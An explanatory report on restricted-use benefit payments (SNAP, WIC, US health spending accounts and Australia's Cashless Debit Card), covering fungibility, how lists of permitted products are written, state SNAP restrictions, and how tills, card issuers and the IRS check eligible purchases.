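# Restricted-use benefit payments as evidence on enforcing what money may buy

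## Four restricted payments and three questions about them

A restricted-use payment is money or credit that its holder may spend only on goods or sellers the payer allows. Governments have made such payments for decades, first with paper coupons and now mostly with cards. Four of them, which vary widely in what they allow, have left a long record of what happens when a payer tries to control purchases made by someone else. Two are US food programs, the larger covering most food that people take home and the smaller covering particular foods in set amounts. The third is a group of US health accounts that cover medical costs, and the fourth is an Australian welfare card that could be used for almost anything except alcohol, gambling and cash.

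### The four programs

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helps low-income US households buy food. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026), an average of 42.4 million people in 22.6 million households took part each month in fiscal year 2025. The monthly benefit averaged $188.30 a person, or $353.43 a household. The federal government paid the full cost of benefits, $95.8 billion over the year, while the states decided who qualified and issued the cards. Participation has since fallen. The *Nutrition Assistance Program Report* (2026) from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) puts it at 36.6 million people in May 2026, down from 42.2 million a year earlier, with the average benefit almost unchanged. Recipients spend their benefits with an electronic benefits transfer (EBT) card,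 which works like a debit card but cannot be used to withdraw cash from a SNAP balance. Benefits can buy most food for preparation at home, and seeds and plants that produce food, but not alcohol, tobacco or hot meals. By late September 2026, USDA had also approved requests from 18 states to bar other items, such as sugary drinks and candy, not counting five states whose waivers are on hold because of litigation.

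The Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children (WIC) is far smaller and restricts purchases much more tightly. It serves pregnant women, new mothers, infants and children under five who have low family incomes and some nutritional risk. Hodges and Jones (2026), in *The Food and Nutrition Assistance Landscape*, report 6.9 million participants a month in fiscal year 2025, an average food cost of $64.71 each and total spending of $7.7 billion. A family can receive benefits for several members. The National Center for Children in Poverty (2026) puts the benefit for a single parent with an infant and a young child at $260 to $380 a month. The federal government makes grants to state agencies. In local clinics, a nutritionist, nurse or doctor assesses each applicant and prescribes the foods, so a WIC benefit is mostly a list of foods and quantities. Only the part for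 fruit and vegetables is a sum of money, called a cash-value benefit in the federal rules (eCFR, *Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants and Children*, 2026). The same rules make WIC a supplement to SNAP, so a family may receive both.

Tax law governs US health accounts. An employee with a flexible spending account (FSA) sets aside part of their pay before tax, up to $3,400 in 2026, and spends it on medical costs. In a health reimbursement arrangement (HRA), the employer provides all the money and sets the amount. Both often come with a payment card. SIGIS, the non-profit standards body that keeps a common list of eligible products for these cards, explains that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) limits them to health care sellers and to other shops whose tills can identify eligible goods, with an exception for some pharmacies. The IRS also requires substantiation, meaning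 proof that a purchase was eligible. A third type, the health savings account (HSA), lets its holder withdraw money for anything, but the holder owes income tax on whatever is not spent on medical costs, plus a 20 percent penalty before the age of 65.

Australia's Cashless Debit Card put part of a person's existing welfare payment into a restricted account, without adding any money. The law allowed a trial from 1 February 2016, and the first cards came into use that March in Ceduna, South Australia, and in April in the East Kimberley region of Western Australia. According to the Australian National Audit Office, 80 percent of the payment in those places went onto the card and 20 percent into the person's ordinary bank account. Most people who joined later in the Northern Territory had a half-and-half split. The card worked at most shops in the country, but not for alcohol, gambling, cash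 withdrawals or cash-like products such as some gift cards. In February 2022 it had 16,685 active participants.

The Labor Party promised to abolish the Cashless Debit Card, won the 2022 election and passed the repeal that September. The program ran until 5 March 2023, and its successor, enhanced Income Management, began the next day. The successor uses the same technology on a new card, the SmartCard, and also bars tobacco and pornography. The law moved people in the Northern Territory, Cape York and Doomadgee to the new program, while people elsewhere could leave or volunteer. The Australian National Audit Office found that only 181 of the 4,039 people who had transferred by 10 March 2023 had chosen to. The Department of Social Services' *Income Management (IM) and enhanced IM* (2026) shows 33,069 people on some form of income management in July 2026, 25,517 of them on the enhanced version.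 The enhanced version has more participants than the Cashless Debit Card had in any audited count, partly because an older scheme, the BasicsCard, closed to newcomers in 2023 and its participants could switch.

### The parties to a payment

Each of these payments involves the same five parties. The payer provides the money and sets the rule, and the holder spends the money. The retailer, called a vendor in WIC rules, sells the goods. The card issuer keeps the account and supplies the card, and a network carries messages between the retailer's terminal and the issuer.

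| Program | Payer | Holder | Retailer | Card issuer | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | Federal government | Low-income household | Store or website with USDA authorization | State agency, through contractors | EBT |
| WIC | Federal government, through grants to states | Mother, or a child's parent or caretaker | Vendor with state authorization | State agency | EBT |
| FSA and HRA cards | Employer, in an FSA largely from the employee's own pay | Employee | Health care provider, pharmacy or shop that meets IRS conditions | Card issuer working with a plan administrator | Visa, Mastercard or a PIN debit network |
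| Cashless Debit Card | Australian government | Welfare recipient | Most merchants with card terminals | Indue or Traditional Credit Union | Visa or eftpos, Australia's domestic debit network |

The division of labor matters because the payer is not present at the sale. SNAP had 266,876 authorized retailers in fiscal year 2025, and the federal government cannot watch every purchase. The retailer sees the items being bought. In an ordinary card payment, the issuer sees the seller and the total but not the items, so it matters a great deal whether the check happens at the card or at the till. The retailer also has a financial reason to allow a sale, since it earns nothing by refusing one.

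### Three questions

People who disagree about whether a restriction works are often answering different questions.

One question is whether the system refused a forbidden purchase, such as a bottle of wine. Terminals and tills can record whether the card payment went through, so this is the easiest of the three to count. The system can also make the opposite error, a wrongful decline, by refusing a purchase that the rule allows.

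Another question is whether the holder, or someone else, converted the value into something the payer did not allow. GAO's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, gives the standard example, in which a store charges $100 to a SNAP card, hands the holder $50 in cash and no food, and collects $100 from the government. The sale may look ordinary because there is no forbidden product for the till to reject. Holders can also buy allowed goods and resell them, and WIC's rules treat even an offer to sell the food online as a violation. Evidence on conversion comes from undercover visits and odd patterns in transaction data, and it is always incomplete because both sides want to hide the deal.

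The last question is whether the restriction changed what the household consumed, such as whether it ate more or better food, or drank less alcohol, than it would have otherwise. Till records can't answer this because they don't show what the household would have consumed without the restriction. A researcher has to estimate that from similar people whose money was unrestricted, or by comparing the same people before and after the restriction began.

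Suppose a woman has $100 on a food card and $100 in cash, and she wants $100 worth of groceries and a $20 bottle of wine. The till refuses the card for the wine, so she pays for the groceries with the card and the wine with cash, and has $80 left. The refusal worked, nobody converted any benefits, and she broke no rule. Yet she buys exactly what she would have bought if the payer had given her $100 in cash instead of the card.

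The Australian record shows how easily an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to another. The 2015 law gave the card trial several aims, including reducing the welfare money available for alcohol, gambling and illegal drugs, and finding out whether that reduction decreased violence or harm. A card that blocks those purchases and withholds cash meets the first aim almost automatically, but the second requires evidence about behavior. When Parliament turned the trial into a program in December 2020, it replaced the second aim with helping people budget. In 2022 the Australian National Audit Office concluded that the responsible department had not demonstrated that the card was meeting its objectives. Two years later the office examined the successor program and found no plan for an evaluation. It did find monthly reports on the blocking of items at tills, but these did not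 cover every shop with the technology. The University of Adelaide's evaluation of the first three card sites did treat the questions separately, with workarounds in one chapter and drinking in another, and it listed the lack of an experimental design among its limitations.

How much each question matters depends on the payer's goal. SNAP's stated purpose is to increase a household's power to buy food, and a family that uses the benefit for its usual groceries and the cash this frees up for the electricity bill has not obviously defeated that purpose. An FSA gives a tax break on medical costs that many holders would have had anyway. A card meant to reduce drinking fails if its holders drink as much as before, even if shops refuse every attempt to buy alcohol with it.

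AI agents are AI systems that act on behalf of a person or organization (the principal), for example by making purchases. People who design payments for these agents face the same three questions, because they too give spending power to a holder and cannot watch every purchase. A log of refused payments does not show whether an agent turned an allowed purchase into something else, or whether the restriction changed what it finally obtained.

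### Fungibility

The woman with the wine made use of fungibility, which means that a holder can spend restricted money on a planned purchase and use the freed cash for anything. How much cash this frees depends on how much of the allowed good the holder would have bought anyway.

Suppose a household already spends $600 a month of its own cash on food, and it starts receiving $400 a month in food benefits. It can pay for $400 of its groceries with the benefit card and the other $200 with cash. It then eats as before and has $400 of cash free for rent, shoes or beer, without breaking any rule. It may well spend some of that on better food, as households often do when they have more money. But it would have had the same choice with $400 in cash, so the restriction has no effect on what it buys.

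A household that would otherwise spend $300 on food can pay for all of it with the card, which frees $300 in cash. The remaining $100 of benefits can buy only food, so if the household uses the full benefit within the rules, its food spending rises to at least $400. The restriction causes only part of that $100 increase. If the household had received $400 in cash, it might have raised its food spending to $340 because it was better off, in which case the restriction accounts for the other $60. In general, if the benefit is B and a household would spend F on food after receiving B in cash, the restriction makes no difference when F is at least B, and raises food spending by B − F when F is smaller.

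The same arithmetic affects whether a household has reason to sell its benefits for cash. The $600 household would be foolish to sell them to a store at 50 cents on the dollar if it can wait until it next needs groceries, because it can then free the full $400 at no cost. The $300 household has $100 that it can use only for food it does not much want, and it may be willing to sell that part for half its value in cash. So the more a restriction constrains what a household consumes, the more reason the household has to get around it.

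SNAP benefits are calculated on the assumption that many holders are in the first position. A household's benefit is the maximum for its size minus 30 percent of its net income, which it is expected to spend on food. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a three-person household with $400 of net monthly income. For fiscal year 2027, the maximum is $808, the expected contribution is $120, and the benefit is $688. If the family spends $808 on food, the benefit covers only part of its food budget and the restriction does not bind, but the family does not have to spend the $120. In fiscal year 2024, 37.1 percent of SNAP households received the maximum benefit, so they were expected to contribute nothing. For them, it is harder to predict from the formula alone whether the restriction binds.

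The calculation is reversed for the Australian card, because the limit was on the cash left over. On a welfare payment of 1,000 Australian dollars, an 80/20 split put $800 on the card and left $200 that the holder could spend on anything. Someone who had been spending $150 on alcohol could continue, and pay for food and rent by card, but someone who had been spending $350 had to cut back by $150, find cash elsewhere or find a way around the card.

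These sums show what holders can do, but finding out what they actually do takes measurement. We can predict from the sums, though, that a rule's effect depends on how many goods it allows. Almost every household buys food, so a rule that allows nearly all food will often not change what people buy. A narrower list, such as WIC's, is more likely to include goods the holder would not have bought. A family that already buys infant formula saves the full price when WIC supplies it, but a family that gets a cereal it would never have chosen saves nothing, and either eats the cereal or leaves it in the store.

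## Writing the list of permitted purchases

A till can only read a product's barcode and look the number up in a file. A payer who wants people to buy "nutritious food" therefore has to turn the phrase into a written test, apply the test to tens of thousands of products, and give retailers the results in a form their software can use. Someone makes a judgment at every stage, and a product can be misclassified at any of them.

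The payer also has to decide what happens to products that nobody has considered. WIC uses an approved list, so the till refuses anything that is not on it. SNAP allows most food apart from a few exclusions, and the state restrictions of 2026 add to them. For someone choosing among groceries, this is in effect a prohibited list, and the till allows anything that is not on it.

Suppose a manufacturer launches a low-sugar cereal and a new soda on the same day. A WIC family cannot use its benefits for the cereal until the state adds the barcode to its list. A SNAP family in a state that restricts soda may be able to use its benefits for the soda until someone adds that barcode to the prohibited list. The WIC family discovers the omission at the checkout and has a reason to complain, but nobody there has a reason to report the soda.

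### From prescription to barcode in WIC

The foods that a WIC clinic prescribes, known as the food package, appear on the family's card as balances, each a number of units. USDA's *WIC EBT Operating Rules* (2024) sort foods into categories, such as milk, and subcategories, such as skim or whole milk. North Carolina counts milk in gallons, eggs in dozens and cereal in ounces, according to the state health department's course for WIC shops, *Renewal Training for Currently Authorized WIC Program Vendors* (2023). Some units cover several types of a food, and the till uses these only after the units for the specific type run out.

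The state then writes criteria for the products that can fill each category. In North Carolina, breakfast cereal must come in a package of roughly 12 ounces or more and contain no more than 6 grams of sugar per dry ounce. Yogurt can contain up to 40 grams of sugar per cup. Bread must be whole grain or whole wheat and come in a 16-ounce loaf. The sugar limits are for nutrition, but the loaf size seems to be set mostly so that whole loaves add up to the amount a family is allowed. Infant formula has the strictest criteria, since the family must buy the brand, size, type and quantity listed on its account.

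Next, the state applies the criteria to actual products and publishes an authorized product list, a file of barcodes and the short codes that shops use for loose produce. Each entry gives the product's category, its subcategory and the number of units it uses up. Shops must load a new version within 48 hours, and their systems must handle 50,000 products for each state agency. The till deducts the quantity given in this file, even if the label shows a different one. If a manufacturer adds 2 free ounces to a 16-ounce box of cereal, the family gets 18 ounces but uses only 16 from its balance.

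At the checkout, the holder enters a PIN and the till retrieves the balances. It looks up each barcode in the file, finds the category and subcategory, and compares the quantity with what remains. Under USDA's rules, the till must reject an item if the barcode is not on the list, the family's benefits do not include that food, or too few units remain. The shop must then let the holder pay some other way or leave the item. The holder cannot split the price of one item between WIC and cash, except for fruit and vegetables.

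When a WIC card holds quantities of food, a family has no reason to look for a cheaper shop, because a gallon of milk uses up one gallon of its balance whatever the shop charges. A SNAP holder who overpays for milk, by contrast, has less left for other food. WIC therefore needs some other restraint on price, so states set a maximum price for each product.

North Carolina divides its shops into seven peer groups by type of store, number of branches and, for grocers, whether the area is urban. For each barcode, the state averages the prices that shops in the group have charged WIC and sets the ceiling two standard deviations (a measure of how widely prices spread) above that average. If the average for a dozen eggs is $4.50 and the standard deviation is 40 cents, the ceiling is $5.30. If prices followed a bell curve, a little over 2 percent of them would be above the ceiling, so it mainly limits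 unusually high prices.

The method's weakness is that the shops' own prices determine the ceiling, so it rises if they all charge more. One expensive shop in a small group raises both the average and the spread, which loosens the limit on itself. North Carolina has other rules that help. It no longer publishes the ceilings, and a shop may not charge WIC customers more than it charges anyone else. The state also refuses to authorize shops that earn more than half of their food revenue from WIC, which would have few other customers to keep their prices down. The ceilings do not apply to specialized infant formulas, or to fruit and vegetables that families buy with the cash-value benefit.

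### One basket

A mother in North Carolina might have these benefits left: a gallon of low-fat milk, 12 ounces of cereal, one container of peanut butter, a dozen eggs, and $10 for fruit and vegetables. The prices in this example are invented, and the ceiling for eggs is the $5.30 given above.

| Item | What the till finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gallon of 1% milk, $4.00 | On the list, enough units, price below the ceiling | WIC pays $4.00 |
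| 18-ounce box of an approved cereal, $4.80 | On the list, but she has only 12 ounces left | The till refuses it |
| 16-ounce jar of a new store-brand peanut butter, $2.50 | Barcode not on the list | The till refuses it |
| Dozen eggs, $6.00 | On the list, enough units, price above the ceiling | She gets the eggs and the shop receives $5.30 |
| Fruit, $10.25 | $10.00 available | WIC pays $10.00 and she pays the remaining 25 cents, plus any tax on it |

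The shopper's benefit covers this brand of cereal, though not in the larger box she chose. She could have used it for a 12-ounce box, but she can't put those 12 ounces toward the larger one and pay for the rest herself.

The peanut butter is harder to classify. It is a plain 16-ounce jar that meets all the state's written criteria, but its barcode is missing from the file. Whether this is a wrongful decline depends on whether "the rule" means the criteria or the list. The till applied the list correctly, but to the mother, the program has refused her peanut butter of the kind it promised. The shop can report the error, and the state or its contractor must correct the list, but the correction will come too late for today's purchase.

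The shopper may never learn that anything was wrong when she buys the eggs, because NCDHHS forbids the shop to ask her for the missing 70 cents. The shop chose the price, and it bears the loss. It might respond by charging less, but it can't simply stop selling eggs, because the state requires most WIC shops to stock a minimum range of foods, including two dozen eggs and six packages of cereal. This requirement matters to families because an approved list is of little use if their local shop doesn't carry the foods on it.

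Fruit and vegetables are an exception to the approved list as well as to the rule on split payments. States must let families buy any fresh fruit or vegetable that the regulations do not specifically exclude, so for produce WIC works almost like a list of prohibited items. North Carolina's exclusions include party trays, fruit baskets and herbs for flavoring. Shops often use their own codes for produce and must match these to the standard codes themselves. They code a mixed bag as the fruit or vegetable it contains most of. With the state's permission, a shop can put all its fresh produce under a single code, 4469, but the state then no longer learns which produce the family bought. Retailers therefore do the classifying for a small part of WIC, whereas under the SNAP restrictions many of them have had to classify every drink and sweet they sell.

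### The state restrictions on SNAP

States restrict SNAP purchases through waivers, which are federal permissions to depart from the program's usual rules and initially last two years. On 12 November 2026, USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers* listed 23 states. It marked the approvals for Colorado, Iowa, Tennessee and West Virginia as void because of a June court ruling. Nebraska lost its approval in the same ruling but was back on the list with a new date.

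The page names the Food and Nutrition Administration (FNA), formerly the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), as the responsible agency within USDA. The agency still used its old name in a letter of 12 May 2026. The letter in which USDA (2025) approved Arkansas's waiver originally carried the old name too, but the copy USDA now posts has the new one.

*Map shows states with SNAP benefit restrictions as more rules come in* (Higham, 2026) counted 12 states with restrictions in force in early November. Another seven have approval for restrictions that start later. *SNAP benefits update* (Blake, 2026) reports that Nebraska's start date has moved again, from 1 December to 1 January 2027.

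| Start date | State | What SNAP benefits may not buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Indiana | Soft drinks, candy |
| 1 January 2026 | Utah | Soft drinks |
| 15 February 2026 | Idaho, Oklahoma | Soda or soft drinks, candy |
| 18 February 2026 | Louisiana | Soft drinks, energy drinks, candy |
| 1 April 2026 | Texas | Sweetened drinks, candy |
| 20 April 2026 | Florida | Soda, energy drinks, candy, prepared desserts |
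| 1 July 2026 | Arkansas | Soda, drinks with less than 50% juice, energy drinks, other "unhealthy drinks," candy |
| 1 November 2026 | Montana | High-sugar drinks, energy drinks, candy, prepared desserts |
| 1 November 2026 | North Dakota, South Carolina | Sweetened drinks, energy drinks, candy |
| 1 November 2026 | Virginia | Sweetened beverages |
| 1 January 2027 | Nebraska | Soda, soft drinks, energy drinks; candy from 1 March |
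| 1 February 2027 | Wyoming | Sweetened carbonated drinks |
| 15 February 2027 | Kansas | Soft drinks, candy |
| 15 February 2027 | Missouri | Candy, prepared desserts, certain "unhealthy beverages" |
| 1 April 2027 | Hawaii | Soft drinks |
| 1 April 2027 | Ohio | Sugar-sweetened drinks, all fountain drinks |
| 1 February 2028 | Nevada | Sugar-sweetened drinks, candy |

All 12 restrictions in force cover sweet drinks of some kind, and 10 also cover candy. But a till has to accept or reject each individual bottle and bar, and the states decide which to reject in very different ways.

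Iowa, whose restriction ran from January until the June ruling, based its list on its sales tax. With minor exceptions, SNAP benefits could not buy taxable food. This was practical because shops already have to know which products to tax. But the tax code was not written with nutrition in mind. A sweet that contains flour does not count as candy, and whether prepared food is taxed can depend on how the shop serves it.

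Arkansas set a threshold of 50 percent juice, but it also had to classify drinks for which juice content is irrelevant. It used the product categories of GS1, which maintains global standards for product codes. In May 2026 the state added detail to its definitions to make them easier for retailers to apply. USDA's *Arkansas SNAP Food Restriction Demonstration Project Waiver* (2026) lists the definitions, which cover 11 kinds of drink and five kinds of candy, most with a note of what benefits can still buy.

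Utah restricts only soft drinks, which it defines as non-alcoholic drinks made with carbonated water, flavoring, and either sugar or an artificial sweetener. Drinks that contain milk, a milk substitute, or more than 50 percent juice are exempt.

*States’ SNAP Food Choice Restrictions* (Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton, 2026) applies the definitions to products sold in stores. It was written for the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group that opposes the waivers, and its results are the group's interpretations, not official decisions. The Iowa column below uses those results, while the other two columns apply the states' definitions directly.

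| Could SNAP benefits buy it? | Iowa, January to June 2026 | Arkansas | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet soda | No | No | No |
| Still lemonade with little juice | No | No | Yes |
| Plain M&M's | No | No | Yes |
| Kit Kat, which contains flour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chocolate powder for mixing with milk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fruit cup that the shop sells with a fork | No | Yes | Yes |

Iowa would have allowed a slice of cake sold with a fork. It also treated two identical cold deli sandwiches differently if the shop sold one by weight and the other by the piece.

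Indiana exempts drinks that contain milk, so SNAP can buy a sweetened bottled coffee there only if it contains milk. Arkansas does the opposite, allowing bottled coffee without milk or creamer but not a bottled latte. The Arkansas definitions are also unclear about sparkling cider made entirely from juice, because they permit products with 50 to 100 percent juice but exclude fruit-based carbonated drinks. Utah plainly allows the cider.

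Other states chose other tests. Tennessee's waiver, which the court struck down before it took effect, depended on the order of ingredients. Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton compare two versions of the Payday candy bar. The chocolate-coated one has 40 grams of added sugar and lists sugar first, so recipients could not have bought it with benefits. The plain one has 36 grams but lists peanuts first, so it would have been allowed. Hawaii's definition will cover carbonated drinks with more than 10 grams of sugar per serving. That includes a can of sparkling lemonade with 19 grams but not a slightly smaller serving of still lemonade with 27 grams.

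Most products are not like the odd pairs that opponents of the waivers naturally pick. Every state that restricts soda restricts ordinary cola, for example. Different treatment of near-identical products is a weak objection, because any threshold has that effect. A drink with 49 percent juice is hardly worse than one with 50, and the same is true of cereals just above and just below WIC's sugar limit. The better criticism is that some states chose to measure things with very little connection to the purpose of the restrictions, such as carbonation, or none, such as a fork. A juice threshold has some connection, because more juice usually means less added sugar.

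States can fix a definition by adding exceptions, but this makes it longer. *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Colorado's governor approved a revised version in November that exempts chocolate milk, baby formula and meal-replacement drinks for weight loss. Each exception corrects a bad result but gives shops one more thing to check about each bottle.

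### Who decides about a disputed product

In WIC, the state's file determines which products the till accepts. A SNAP waiver starts from a definition, which someone still has to turn into a list of barcodes. One trade association counted more than 21,000 restricted items. According to Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton, Iowa considered giving retailers a list of eligible foods but dropped the idea as too tedious and referred them to its sales tax guidance instead.

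Arkansas at first left much of the work to shops. At a legislative hearing in November 2025, a state official described three options for retailers (Vrbin, 2025). They could apply the GS1 categories with the state's guidance, pay a contractor to do so, or apply the broad definitions to their own stock in good faith. Jonathan Dismang, a Republican state senator, called these options "not workable" for small businesses. He feared that shops in places without a big chain would stop taking SNAP because they could not risk putting a product in the wrong category.

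The state has since moved closer to the WIC model. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Retailer Resources* page offers shops a list of restricted products as a downloadable data file, and an address for questions. Two days before the restriction began, the department launched a phone app for shoppers (News From The States, 2026). Shoppers can scan a product to learn whether SNAP will cover it, according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Arkansas Food Assistance Information*. But if a shop has classified its own stock, the app and the till could give different results for the same bottle, and the till's result determines whether the sale goes through.

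USDA approves each state's definitions and any changes to them, and only USDA can penalize a shop under SNAP rules. States may send staff to make test purchases, but they must give the results to USDA.

In guidance of 30 December 2025, USDA explained how it would use this power. Every shop that accepts SNAP gets a 90-day grace period from the date its state's restriction begins. After that, USDA's undercover investigators, who already visit shops to look for fraud, also try to buy restricted items. The first time a shop sells them one, it gets a warning letter. USDA may test the shop again after 30 days, and a second failure leads to "involuntary withdrawal," which means the shop loses its authorization to accept SNAP. The shop can ask for an administrative review, which suspends the withdrawal until there is a decision. It can also reapply if the owner signs a statement acknowledging the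 restrictions.

The grace period in Arkansas ended in late September 2026. In the four states that started on 1 November, it runs until 30 January 2027. A shop that joins SNAP after its state's 90-day grace period has ended does not get one.

The guidance also sets out which state's definition applies. A walk-in shop follows the rules of the state it is in, including for online orders filled from its shelves. A warehouse that is closed to the public follows the rules of the state that issued the card, which it can identify from the card number. So a family from Arkansas can use SNAP to buy soda in a Missouri shop until Missouri's restriction begins in February 2027, but not to order it from a Missouri warehouse.

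These penalties apply to shops that sell a restricted item, and the guidance includes none for refusing an allowed one. So a shopkeeper who is unsure about a sparkling cider has good reason to block it. Selling it by mistake could be the first step toward losing all the shop's SNAP business, while refusing it by mistake costs only the profit on one bottle, unless the customer pays cash, in which case the shop loses nothing.

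## Where a purchase is checked

A shop can block a cider of doubtful eligibility only if its till checks the basket against a list. An ordinary card payment involves no such check, because the card issuer sees only the seller and the total. A benefit provider that wants to control what people buy has to change the till or ask for proof of purchase afterwards.

### The seller, the item and the record

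A merchant-level check allows or refuses a payment based on who the seller is, regardless of what is being bought. It usually relies on the merchant category code (MCC), a four-digit code that card networks use to record a seller's line of business. The code comes with every card payment, so the shop doesn't have to do anything extra. The main weakness is that the check can't distinguish between items at a shop that sells many kinds of goods. True Link sells prepaid cards that let one person limit another's spending. Its *Managing Merchandise Purchases at a Merchant* says the card can't block gift cards, because shops sell them alongside other goods, and suggests asking the cardholder for an itemized receipt. The code can also be wrong. Bank of Ireland's *Gambling blocks for debit cards* says the bank cannot stop a payment to a gambling company that lacks a gambling code.

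An item-level check allows or refuses each product, usually by its barcode. It needs a list, a till that can read the list, and some way for the result to affect the payment. Most of its errors are errors in the list, such as the omission of a jar of peanut butter in the WIC example.

A purchase can be checked at the sale or after it. A receipt reviewed afterward can show exactly what the holder bought, but too late to stop the sale. A holder who has lost the receipt for a real medical bill looks the same as one who spent the money on something else.

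### Which health accounts require proof

In the US, the requirements for item-level checks and substantiation apply to flexible spending account (FSA) and health reimbursement arrangement (HRA) cards, but not to health savings account (HSA) cards. HSA holders don't have to justify their purchases to the shop or their employer, but they are accountable to the tax authority.

The difference comes from the tax law behind each account. An employer's payment toward medical costs is exempt from income tax only if it is specifically for medical care, so the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2003–43* (2003) concluded that a plan must substantiate every claim. When the IRS extended its card rules to general retailers, ThinkAdvisor's *Feds General Retailers Can Take HSA Cards* (2006) pointed out that the law that created HSAs has no such requirement.

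HSA holders report their withdrawals on a form attached to their tax return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8889* (2025), ineligible spending is still subject to income tax and the 20 percent penalty. A 40-year-old who pays income tax at 22 percent and spends $100 of HSA money on concert tickets therefore owes $42. A 66-year-old at the same rate owes $22, because the penalty no longer applies at that age. Neither sends receipts with the return, though Fidelity advises keeping them for at least three years in case of an audit.

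The HSA in effect charges for ineligible spending instead of blocking it, so a holder who badly needs the money for rent can still use it. But holders classify their own purchases, and the IRS may never discover a false report unless it audits the return.

The IRS's *Notice 2006-69* (2006) forbids FSAs and HRAs to accept an employee's own description of a purchase as proof. If a plan does so, every payment from it becomes taxable, including payments for real medical care. Someone independent, such as a shop or an insurer, has to confirm the expense.

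### A pharmacy basket

Shops mainly provide this confirmation through an inventory information approval system, which sorts eligible from ineligible goods at the till. Suppose an employee with $100 in an FSA picks up contact lens solution for $12 and milk for $4 at a pharmacy. Only the solution counts as medical care.

1. The cashier scans both items, and the till looks for each barcode on a list of eligible products. It finds the solution but not the milk.
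2. The till adds up the eligible items, which gives a subtotal of $12.
3. The till sends the issuer a payment request with the eligible amount in special data fields, as Visa's *IIAS Requirements for FSAs and HRAs* describes.
4. The issuer checks the account and approves $12, leaving a balance of $88.
5. The till asks for the other $4, which the employee pays in cash or with another card.
6. The shop stores a record of the purchase in case the IRS later audits the plan.

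The employee does not have to send in a receipt, because the match at the till counts as proof. If the account had held only $9, the issuer could have approved that much and left the employee to pay the other $7. SIGIS advises shops to support such partial approvals, since tills that cannot handle them will have more payments refused. Some plans cover only prescriptions, and they refuse the card if the till doesn't report the prescription amount separately.

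The issuer bases its decision on amounts the shop has calculated. If someone at the pharmacy had marked milk as eligible, the request would have shown $16 of medical goods and the issuer would have had no reason to object. Shops that follow the SIGIS standard reduce this risk because they must use its list for national brands. But they can flag own-label and local products themselves under SIGIS criteria, so the shop judges whether a store-brand lens solution is eligible. The employer remains responsible for meeting the IRS requirements, including record-keeping, although it doesn't control the till.

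The system has stayed in place through several changes in what counts as medical. In 2011, a change in the law meant that over-the-counter medicines needed a prescription to qualify, so the IRS put new conditions on buying them by card. Congress dropped the prescription requirement in 2020 and made menstrual products eligible. Since October 2024, the IRS has also treated condoms as medical care. None of these changes required a new kind of check, but the lists had to change each time, and so did the handling of prescriptions.

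### Sellers that do not sort their goods

Medical providers such as dentists have no barcodes to scan, so the rules let them accept the cards without an inventory system. The issuer recognizes these providers by their MCCs. It can therefore see that the money went to a dentist, but not whether it paid for a filling, which is eligible, or tooth whitening, which is not.

The IRS at first treated pharmacies in the same way. But many also sold a lot of non-medical goods, and *Notice 2007-2* (2007) tightened the rules, partly to treat pharmacies and other shops more equally. Supermarkets, discount stores and wholesale clubs could accept the cards without an inventory system only until the end of 2007. Pharmacies had until the end of 2008, and *Notice 2008-104* (2008) then extended that deadline.

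Under the 90 percent rule, a pharmacy can still do without the system if at least 90 percent of its gross receipts in the previous year came from medical items. The rule applies to each location separately. A pharmacy with $2 million in annual sales could take up to $200,000 of that from non-medical items such as shampoo, greeting cards and milk. SIGIS keeps a register of these pharmacies based on their owners' declarations, and issuers approve payments by the store's identification number. A supermarket's pharmacy counter cannot register on its own, and a telehealth company cannot register even if it has a pharmacy's MCC.

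If our employee had gone to a 90 percent pharmacy, the card could have paid the full $16. The issuer would have seen only an approved shop and a total, and no one would have found out about the milk unless the plan asked for a receipt.

Merchant-level checks also refuse purchases that they should allow. In IRS (2018), a letter to US Senator Martin Heinrich, the agency responded to a complaint from a man whose FSA card had failed at a medical facility. He had been told, "This is not an IRS qualified merchant based on its merchant code." The IRS replied that it requires the restriction, but that the provider and the card issuer determine the codes. SIGIS says that the acquirer, the company that handles the seller's card payments, assigns them. With responsibility divided, a patient may have trouble finding anyone who can correct a code.

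The man could still pay some other way and claim the money back with proof of the expense. Thomson Reuters' *Where Can Health FSA Participants Use Debit Cards* explains that the card may not be used in a shop without an inventory system, even for eligible goods. Someone buying aspirin there could also pay another way and claim the money back. A wrongful decline is therefore mostly an inconvenience to an FSA holder with other money. SNAP has no equivalent claim for a shopper who pays cash for food that the till wrongly refused.

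### Proof from the amount

Requiring a receipt after every doctor's visit would defeat much of the purpose of a card, so the IRS accepts some kinds of automatic proof. A repeat charge is accepted if it matches an approved one in amount, provider and time period. An insurer's statement also counts as proof. If a doctor charges $150 and the insurer reports that the patient owes 20 percent, the plan can pay the $30 without a receipt.

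Copayment matching is more of an inference. A copayment is the fixed sum that an insured patient pays for a service, such as $15 for a visit to the doctor. If the card pays exactly this amount at a doctor's office, the plan may assume that the charge was a copayment. Notice 2006-69 extended this to combinations of copayments, up to five times the highest one for the type of service. The notice gives these examples, for a health plan with copayments of $5 for generic prescriptions and $10 for others:

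| Purchase at a pharmacy | Charge | Does the amount prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Five non-generic prescriptions | $50 | Yes |
| Three generic and three non-generic prescriptions | $45 | Yes |
| Six non-generic prescriptions | $60 | No, because it exceeds five times $10 |
| Two non-generic prescriptions and an over-the-counter medicine | $27 | No, because no combination of copayments gives $27 |

All four purchases are medical, but two fail the check, so the employee has to produce receipts for legitimate expenses. The check can also pass a purchase that isn't medical. With these copayments, every multiple of $5 up to $50 passes, so $20 of bath salts from a 90 percent pharmacy would look the same as two prescriptions.

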